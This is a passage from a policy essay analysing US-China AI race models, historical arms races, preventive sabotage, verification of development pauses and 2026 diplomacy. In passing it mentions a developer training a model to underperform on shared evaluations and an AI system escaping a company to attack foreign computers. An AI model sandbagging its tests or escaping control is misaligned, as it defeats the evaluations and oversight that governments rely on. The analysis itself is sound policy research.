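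Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". In their safest case, a team does not know its own capability. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It is less true of companies that test their models every week, though METR's visit to Anthropic showed how unsure even insiders can be. For the United States and China, it is more useful to compare knowing only one's own capability with knowing both sides' capabilities, and the difference in risk between those two cases is much smaller.

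### When the leader has the gap wrong

The formulas assume that what each team believes is true. Suppose instead that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 20% when it could have won with 80%. It still wins, but the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 20%.

If the leader is really 0.2 ahead but believes it is 0.8 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 80%, and a rival that expected this could win with a level just under 60%. The chance of disaster would then be about 40%, half what it would have been had the leader known the truth, but the leader would lose. So in this model, overestimating a rival leads to more disasters, and underestimating it leads to defeats. At enmity 1, the leader considers disaster and defeat equally bad. A third country that cared only about accidents would prefer the leader to underestimate its rival.

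### Adding luck

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck matter as well. If two states' performances, meaning capability minus safety, are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the result and the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

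Decisiveness (m) sets how much a state gains by cutting corners on safety. If two states know they are exactly level, each chooses a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), capped at 1 (full safety). The next table applies the model to two pairs of states, with enmity at 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Disaster risk if the states know they are level | Disaster risk if they know they are 1 point apart |
|---|---|---|
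| 3 | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

When rivals learn that the gap in their capabilities is wide, they take fewer risks, whether decisiveness is high or low. Learning that the gap is narrow is far more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a side's odds of winning.

Whether public knowledge is more dangerous overall depends on how these two effects average out. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with a range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. This disadvantage doesn't keep growing as luck disappears. With no luck at all, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 49% risk of disaster under both public and private knowledge at the same settings.

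Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. A value of 6 is high, since at that value a state that took no precautions would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival more than 99% of the time. The two settings in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model are equivalent to 10 and 5, which fall on either side of the crossing point.

Whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer depends partly on how much full safety requires. If it takes a few per cent of a company's research budget, skipping it would come nowhere near guaranteeing victory, and openness would probably help. If it takes years of slowdown, as Lifland thinks, a state that skipped it would almost certainly win, and news of a close race would be dangerous.

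Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low while researchers are still looking for something that works and high when they are improving an existing technology. By that test, the decisiveness of AI development has increased since 2023, when their paper cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. But DeepSeek's success with a small fraction of Meta's computing power shows that a good idea can still make up for a large disadvantage in resources.

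### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases. In each, they judge how much risk a country was willing to take when it was behind or believed it was behind.

| Case | Gap with the leader | Knowledge of capabilities | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, 1950s | Large | Private | High |
| Space race | Small | Public | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Small | Private | Low |
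| States in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low |

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the missile race, Khrushchev hoped that the United States would give up once it thought it was far behind. But because Soviet capabilities were secret, the Americans only suspected that they were behind, so they rushed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

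Their own figures make this doubtful. They report that the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and that by 1965 it had more than 1,000. By then Washington knew it had a large lead, which in the model should have calmed it. The model can't account for the momentum of the Minuteman programme, because each state chooses only once, based on what it knows at that moment.

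Disclosure would also have required Khrushchev to give up his bluff. Emery-Xu and colleagues designed the model for races to develop a new technology that might cause an accident, which they distinguish from races to build more of an existing weapon. By the early 1960s, the missile race was mostly the second kind.

The space race is better evidence that a close and visible contest makes people hurry. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. Afterwards the programme became urgent. A launch failed in December 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit the next month. But a failed launch harms the country that attempts it, not its rival, so the case is little evidence of whether people would risk a shared disaster.

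South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990. The secrecy probably kept other countries from responding strongly. South Africa is a poor example of a close race, though, because it was not trying to overtake either superpower and had no obvious competitor at its own level.

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have stayed out of a race that they would clearly lose. They also had other reasons, such as access to civilian nuclear technology and fear of retaliation, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The Soviet Union is a counterexample, because it knew after Hiroshima that it was years behind and hurried to catch up. The model can explain this by high enmity, as it does for North Korea. But since it can explain either response, it needs an independent measure of enmity before the race begins.

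The main evidence for the model's account of decisiveness is the Manhattan Project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed and governments expected a bomb to work. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The project's scientists had calculated that this was very unlikely. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at the same time as decisiveness.

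### When the side behind gambles

In both models, states that know they are evenly matched take the most risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) reaches a different result by letting the competitors wait. In each period, a state can use the technology now or wait and learn more. The more it knows, the more safely it can achieve a given level of performance. Each state can always see how much the other knows.

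Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level each have a fair chance of winning honestly, so they may not risk cheating. A runner who is far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is the one who will probably lose otherwise but could still win by cheating.

A simplified calculation shows when the laggard gambles. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it uses its present technology immediately, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing to its rival. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and a rival's victory as a loss equal to enmity. Gambling cuts the chance of a rival's victory from 100% to 50% but adds an 11% chance of disaster, so gambling is better if half of enmity is more than 0.11, or enmity is above 0.22. If the laggard's technology were worse and gave it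 only a 9% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.55.

In the full model, waiting has some value, so the thresholds are different, but enmity and the quality of the laggard's technology still matter in the same way. The race is safer if the laggard catches up when enmity multiplied by quality is high, and safer if the laggard stays behind when that figure is lower. If the figure is low enough, neither side uses the technology until it is fully safe.

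China in 2026 seems more likely to cut corners to catch up than to give up. Its developers are only months behind, and their models are already useful for research and cyberattacks. If Chinese leaders came to believe that automated research in America would soon make the race unwinnable for them, news of a widening gap could make them more reckless, the opposite of the calming effect in the other two models. This depends on whether they think the race has a finish line, and Chan's account of Beijing's priorities gives some reason to doubt that they do.

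Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can increase the total risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the states hold back from using their most powerful technology while its chance of causing disaster is above about 20%. If research cuts that chance to just under 17%, both states use the technology at every stage, and the total risk rises. A larger improvement would bring the total risk back down.

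### An experiment on falling behind

These are claims about what rational states would do, and people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a simple online version of the race, each running a company and competing against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A player who was one step behind could catch up by choosing Unsafe twice while the other chose Safe.

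The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 338 people from 172 pairs. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

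The findings about competition came from analyses not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival did. The figure is 57% in a second analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, players who were further ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

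The experiment is therefore fair evidence that recklessness can spread from one competitor to the other, but weak evidence that falling behind causes recklessness. The players were ordinary people competing for a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the person who had taken the risk. They could also always see each other's progress, so the experiment did not test the value of intelligence about a rival. Testing that would require hiding the rival's position from some pairs and showing it to others.

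### Publishing an estimate or keeping it secret

A government that estimates how far its rival lags behind it can use the estimate privately or publish it. A published estimate reaches the government's own companies and voters, who may press for faster or slower AI development. It also reaches the rival, which learns how it compares and what the government believes.

AI developers react to news of each other's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding models a company that finds a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare their defences, but it also gives a competitor evidence that the company has made progress.

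In Ding's numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. If the company can also warn defenders confidentially, this falls to 8%, and the warnings reduce accidents more than six times as much as before. The rate falls because advanced companies would all switch to the confidential channel if public warnings often provoked the competitor. Public warnings would then come only from companies with little progress to reveal, and the competitor would have no reason to react to them. The competitor therefore reacts rarely enough that some advanced companies still warn in public. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, so the size of the drop isn't a forecast.

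Washington could likewise share an estimate privately with its own AI companies, its allies or Beijing. A private message to Khrushchev in 1961 might have humiliated him less than the Kennedy administration's public speech did, although he would still have learned that his bluff had failed.

Publishing reassuring estimates and keeping alarming ones secret works only until people notice. Suppose a wide gap and a narrow gap are equally likely, and the government produces a reliable estimate 70% of the time. If it publishes only when the gap is wide, it will be silent in 65 cases out of 100, and the gap will be narrow in 50 of those. Anyone who understood the policy would take silence to mean a 77% chance of a close race. A government can avoid this by publishing on a fixed schedule whatever the result, or by never publishing.

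A released model's capabilities can hardly be kept secret, because anyone can test it. The main alternatives to a careful official estimate such as CAISI's are careless unofficial ones, and the race models provide no good reason to withhold the official estimate.

Deciding whether to publish an estimate of the rival's secret models is harder. If the estimate shows a wide gap and the evidence is strong, publishing it could relieve domestic pressure to race, but it might also provoke the side behind to gamble. If it shows a narrow gap, officials need to know, but announcing it could push both sides to cut safety. A false report of a narrow gap would do the same damage as a true one, because each side acts on what it believes. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for announcing a close race than for briefing a president about the possibility.

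Knowing a rival's capability reduces the risk in some models but not in others, while lower enmity doesn't raise the risk in any of them. If each side had less to fear from the other's success, for example because both expected to share in the benefits, a narrow gap in capability would be less dangerous whether or not either side knew about it. A government can try to reduce enmity without first finding out how far ahead it is.

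### What the models leave out

Some safety work makes a system more useful, since customers and researchers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't hide its mistakes. The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. leave this out and treat safety only as something that slows a team down. If the first 30% of precautions didn't reduce performance, two equally capable teams in a race without luck would keep that 30%, and the chance of disaster would be 70% instead of 100%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In this model, extra money always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on market size.

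The basic versions also assume that the two sides differ only in capability. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let one state care less about a disaster, as they suspect autocracies do. The more careful state then also invests less in safety, because it expects its rival to take less care. So a government's beliefs about how much its rival fears an accident can matter, along with its estimate of the capability gap. In another extension, the loser's project can also cause the disaster, and both sides take less care because each controls only part of the danger. This extension is probably closer to AI, where a company that comes second may still finish its system.

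The most important simplification in these two models is that each side chooses its safety level only once. Real governments can watch each other and respond, but a state can reward a rival's restraint only if it can see it. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), competitors can see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. If rivals can respond to each other over time, secrecy could be more dangerous than it appears in a single round, even when the two sides are close.

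## How a rival responds to racing and whether its pause can be detected

Racing may change how a rival behaves. China could respond to an American race by speeding up, giving up, or trying to sabotage the American project. If America paused, China could pause too or use the time to catch up, and Washington would need a way to tell which it was doing.

### Two readings of a rivalry

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of rivalry in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for weakness. Concessions encourage it, as British and French concessions encouraged Hitler in the 1930s, so the safest policy is to be strong and show it. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security. When one arms as a precaution, the other sees a threat and arms too, which leaves both less safe. Many accounts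 of how Europe went to war in 1914 follow this pattern.

The two models imply opposite policies. Firmness stops an aggressor but alarms a frightened state, and the reassurance that would calm a frightened state tempts an aggressor. People who disagree about which policy is right mostly disagree about what the rival wants, so a better estimate of its strength doesn't settle the argument.

| What Americans observe | If weakness invites aggression | If precautions cause alarm |
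|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Race, because Beijing would exploit a pause | Offer a joint slowdown, because a sprint would frighten Beijing into one of its own |
| China orders few of the Nvidia chips it could buy | Beijing is freeing itself from American pressure before a confrontation | Beijing is protecting itself from the next export control |
| Chinese leaders call for joint AI rules | They want to slow the leader down | They fear an accident or an American monopoly |

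Jervis also explained why spirals are hard for the states in them to notice. Officials know their own build-up is defensive and assume the rival knows it too. When the rival builds up in response, they conclude the rival must be aggressive.

A sprint can therefore seem to confirm the fear that prompted it. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50% chance that China will race whatever America does, and a 50% chance that it will race only if America sprints. If America sprints, China races in either case, so the chance that it would have raced anyway is still 50%. If America held back and China did not race, the analysts would know that China races only in response to an American sprint.

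That test could reduce America's lead. If America stopped completely, China raced on, and Washington took three months to notice, a six-month lead would shrink to three.

### How Beijing reads Washington

American officials have given Beijing reasons to expect a race. Two weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A Chinese official who felt the same about an American victory would have a strong reason to race.

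Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw the AI talks planned for that visit as a sign of American fear. They thought Washington wanted the talks because Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and thought this would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

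The first prediction came true in November, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. There is also some evidence for the second prediction. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, as the Chinese try to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind.

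This looks like the start of a spiral, in which American controls lead China to build what the controls were meant to deny it. But commentators who took an invitation to talk as a sign of fear might see an American pause as fear too, which would support the deterrence model. State media also publish what the leadership wants people to believe, which may differ from what it privately thinks.

Making its own chips also doesn't mean that China is running a crash programme to build AGI. If Chan was right in April that Beijing cared more about using AI throughout the economy, Beijing was not then running the state-led AGI effort that some Americans want to race, and an American sprint would be one of the likelier things to prompt Beijing to start one.

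Even the friendly language is ambiguous. After the leaders' May summit in Beijing, both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", which arms control specialists use to mean that neither side gains by striking first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. An American official could therefore think a new chip restriction was allowed under the agreement while a Chinese official thought it was a violation.

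### When a state believes it is about to lose

A state that expects to lose the race could instead damage the leader's project by bribing an employee to corrupt a training run, hacking a data centre's cooling systems, or bombing the building.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this danger to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert action and escalating to attacks on data centres if necessary. The prospect of sabotage would deter states from trying. The threat is plausible because large data centres are hard to hide or defend, and it gives each side a reason to accept inspections that show it isn't racing.

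Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research institute, have examined the risk of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. A state's incentive to attack depends on what its leaders believe about the rival's progress, the harm the rival's victory would do, the chance that an attack would work, and the likely retaliation.

In the fictional example used earlier, a state loses 40 units if its rival wins. Suppose an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing that and would bring retaliation causing a loss of 15 units. Attacking would save 20 units on average if the rival was about to win and nothing if it wasn't, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance that the rival was about to win was above 75%. If leaders thought defeat would mean a loss of 80 units, the threshold would fall to about 38%. Claims that only winning matters and exaggerated reports of the leading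 state's progress both make an attack easier to justify.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, have argued that the parallel with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. In the AI version, a state would have to strike first, based on what it believed a rival was about to achieve. The rival might well treat bombs on its territory as the start of a war.

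An attack might also achieve little. Destroying chips would delay a rival, but copies of a model's weights and the knowledge of how to train it could survive elsewhere. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and raised the idea of joint action with Moscow. They decided not to attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

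Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security has called for defining what intelligence leaders would need before taking such action. At a minimum, they would have to know where the project was, how close it was to the feared capability, and how long an attack would delay it. Setting these requirements before a crisis would make it harder for frightened officials to lower them during one.

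The objection is that a sensible standard of proof may be impossible to meet. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not determine exactly how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. In the earlier example of a search for a secret project, a positive finding meant only a 61% chance that the project was real, below the 75% threshold for justifying an attack. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its intelligence agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

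The threat of attack could also make estimates of a rival's progress less accurate. A state that feared for its data centres would have reason to bury them, spread them out, and refuse to give inspectors a list of sites that an attacker could use to choose targets. The proposal's strongest point is that leaders may consider sabotage even if no state makes it a doctrine. That is a good reason for the two sides to agree on what each would regard as a dangerous sprint, but a much weaker reason to rely on the threat of sabotage to prevent one.

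### Waiting for the other side to stop

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and builds a model to explain the difficulty.

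In the game, two companies develop their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A company that stops cannot restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has built. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. While either company continues, both face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

If two rivals can each see immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever. Once the yearly risk outweighs the yearly growth in profit from continuing, each would stop even if the other already had. Either can then stop, knowing that the other will see it and do the same.

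This outcome may still be very dangerous, because companies that care only about their own profits go much too far even when perfect detection prevents an endless race. In a simple version of the model, suppose a company's progress raises its profit by 50% a year, and the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. The companies stop after 2.3 years, when the risk reaches 50% a year. By then there has been a 53% chance of disaster.

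If a company stops first and its rival learns of this late, the company falls behind while the rival keeps going, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, so the race can continue forever even though both would prefer that both stopped. Outcomes in which both companies stop also remain possible.

For the case where the risk is constant and already outweighs the gain from continuing, Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the slowest detection that rules out an endless race. As an average lag, it is:

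(λ − α + β) / (rα)

λ is the rate of disaster, α is the rate of profit growth from a company's own progress, β is the rate of loss from its rival's progress, and r is the rate at which the company discounts the future. The illustration uses λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the lag could average 15 years. The next table varies two of the figures.

| Discount rate | Longest average lag if disaster takes 12 months of racing on average | Longest average lag if it takes 20 months |
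|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 15 years | 7 years |
| 50% a year | 3 years | 17 months |
| 100% a year | 18 months | 8 months |

Patient companies facing an obvious danger could tolerate very slow detection, but companies that care mostly about the next year or two could not. The same might be true of a government facing an election.

Even if detection is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each company wants the other to stop first, because the one that stops second gets ahead during the detection lag. Both may therefore keep going past the point where they should have stopped, each waiting to learn that the other has stopped. When detection is fast, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag, because a short lag leaves little to gain by waiting.

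### When faster detection backfires

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company thinks its rival may be one that will never stop. The companies can cooperate in two ways, and faster detection affects each way differently.

The two companies could agree to stop on the same day. Each is then tempted to keep working until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, confirmation could take years of dangerous racing, so trusting the agreement may be better. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, but if both companies wait, neither stops.

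Alternatively, one company could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps because a rival willing to follow learns of the stop sooner and spends less time getting ahead.

In the paper's illustration, each company sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the rates are again read as yearly, an agreed stop is possible when the average lag is longer than about 2.3 years. When the lag is between about seven months and 2.3 years, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation returns. A monitoring system that cut the lag from three years to one would therefore do harm, while one that cut it to three months would help.

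Faster detection destroys the chance of cooperation only within a fairly narrow range of distrust. With the illustration's figures, each company must put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. If the discount rate is 50% instead of 10%, the range is about 22% to 36%. When trust is very low, below about 5% in the original illustration, even instant detection cannot stop the race.

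### Hidden progress during a slowdown

A slowdown is easier to reverse than a permanent stop, and a company could secretly speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company developing at full speed. The technology poses no risk while safety research can handle it, but beyond that point a disaster could end both companies' profits. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety research advances.

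If both companies can see each other's progress, the outcome depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond what safety research can handle. Suppose profits are the same as before and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If the rate of disaster beyond that point is below 12.5% a year, joint pacing can't last, because either company would earn more by racing. Between 12.5% and 25%, either racing or joint pacing can last. Above 25%, a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival always raced.

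Moderate danger may be harder to escape than severe danger because it frightens people less. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies lose less speed by waiting for it. If they can move at 80% of top speed instead of half, the two boundaries fall to 5% and 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each company's internal capability stays hidden until it deploys the model, after a fixed lag. A company that secretly returns to full speed gains on its rival throughout the lag. If safety research halves a company's rate of progress, a six-month lag lets it build a three-month lead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but the lead remains.

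The next table applies their formula to a constant danger and a discount rate of 30% a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster when companies outrun safety research | Longest hidden lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 12% | None |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any length |

Small differences in the estimated risk greatly change how long detection can acceptably take, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Two experts who put it at 13% and 20% would disagree about whether monitoring had to catch cheating within a few months or could take years.

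Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators such as METR in a company could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. This would let competitors trust each other's restraint in more situations, so a company could benefit from committing to such openness.

In their model, a hidden system neither earns money nor creates risk until the company deploys it. This leaves out an important danger, because an internal system that helps build its successor could cause a disaster long before its release. That danger should make secret racing somewhat less attractive, since it would arrive before the profits. But monitoring fast enough to keep the companies pacing might be too slow to prevent an accident.

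### What must hold for states

Both papers are about companies that maximise profit. In a footnote in each, Fudenberg and Koh say the results may also apply to the United States and China. The results would apply there only if several conditions held.

Each government would have to be able to stop its own developers. In the models, a company's decision to stop takes effect automatically. In practice, Washington would need legal power over several competing companies, and Beijing would have to control provincial projects and private laboratories as well as its best-known developers. A government could sincerely order a pause and still appear to be cheating if one company ignored the order.

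Both governments would also have to believe that continuing is more dangerous than stopping together, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Even if each could monitor the other perfectly, neither would stop if Chinese leaders thought the risk was small or American leaders thought a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Most of the results above come from models in which the companies start out equal, but America is ahead. If both countries paused for the same length of time, America would keep its lead, and Beijing might reject the pause for that reason. Beijing would be more likely to accept a pause that lasted until China caught up, but Washington would be much less likely to agree to it. Developers in a third country could also overtake both America and China.

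States have options that companies lack. They can threaten to attack each other's data centres, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, or offer concessions on trade or Taiwan in exchange for restraint. They can also resume development after a pause. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that nobody can resume, and Fudenberg and Koh note that its limit on how far the race goes would not hold without that assumption. The threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, but it could also keep both sides racing.

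### Shortening the detection lag

A country that has stopped usually wants its rival to know, so it can open its sites and answer questions, while one that has secretly restarted will try to hide it. The rival may therefore take a few weeks to confirm an honest stop but many months to detect cheating, and a workable agreement needs both times to be short.

Inspectors would look for different things depending on what the pause forbids. To enforce a ban on training very large models, they would have to watch big clusters of chips. A ban on automated research would be much harder to check, because the same model could write code for customers and for its own successor. Inspectors also couldn't rely on watching big clusters to catch this research, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than a single server of eight chips.

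Each side could declare its chips, and inspectors could compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records and check serial numbers on site. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so counting them is more practical than counting software or researchers. But the count has to cover chips that already exist, and Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million of these to remain unexplained even after more work. A count also doesn't show how a country is using its chips.

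Satellites and electricity records can show that a data centre is running, but inspectors would need information from inside, such as the traffic between chips, to find out whether it is training a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on. A developer would later hand over a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. This could reveal forbidden training without someone watching every calculation, but only on chips the inspectors knew about.

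**Inspections.** People can look for undeclared equipment, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. The average delay is easy to estimate. If inspectors visit every T months and have a probability d of noticing a violation on each visit, the average time from the start of cheating to its discovery is:

T × (1/d − 1/2)

With a 50% chance of detection per visit, the average delay in detecting a violation is 18 months for yearly visits, 4.5 months for quarterly ones and six weeks for monthly ones. The delay with quarterly visits would use up most of a six-month lead. The formula assumes that inspectors visit the right building. They would have to rely on ordinary intelligence to find a secret site.

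**Shared evaluations.** Both countries could let trusted testers run the same tests on their best internal models. A sudden jump in scores during a pause would be evidence of cheating. Unlike counting chips, the tests could also help the governments agree about the danger. But a developer could withhold its best model or train it to underperform, and each government would worry about revealing secrets. Anthropic kept most of METR's key evidence from the public and would presumably be more reluctant to show it to Chinese officials.

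*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development through six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Because the methods overlap, a state trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested.

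The most realistic near-term agreement would cover large, known data centres and could begin with declarations and visits. It could reveal a big training run at a declared site fairly quickly, but it would be much less useful for detecting small experiments or a hidden cluster. A state that had stolen the leader's weights could do a lot of research on chips that inspectors never saw.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

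The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow AI development or to let anyone check whether they do. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results. One item sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. It also sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the list does not define an incident. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

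CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. If an AI system escaped from a company and attacked computers in the other country, a quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. A message saying "we have paused" would be much less useful, because a country that had not paused could send the same one.

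Xi publicly urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

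China gives up little by making Wang's offer while America is ahead and unwilling to accept it. Washington could learn more about China's sincerity by proposing something specific, such as an exchange of visits to large Chinese and American data centres. Acceptance would be better evidence of good faith than another speech, though a refusal would not prove bad faith, since the Chinese site might hold military secrets.

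Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be a first step towards shared evaluations, though it falls far short of letting the other side test a secret model. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

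At Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it while racing to build stronger models.

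Bessent made the same distinction, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to be settled.

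## Racing, slowing and hedging with a lead of uncertain size

People who agree about the size of America's lead often disagree about what to do with it. A long lead can be a reason to pause, because America could do so and stay ahead, or a reason to race, because America could win. Some people argue against pausing if the lead is short, while others favor seeking a deal because racing would gain so little. Each conclusion also depends on a second assumption, which its supporters often leave unstated.

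### If the lead is long

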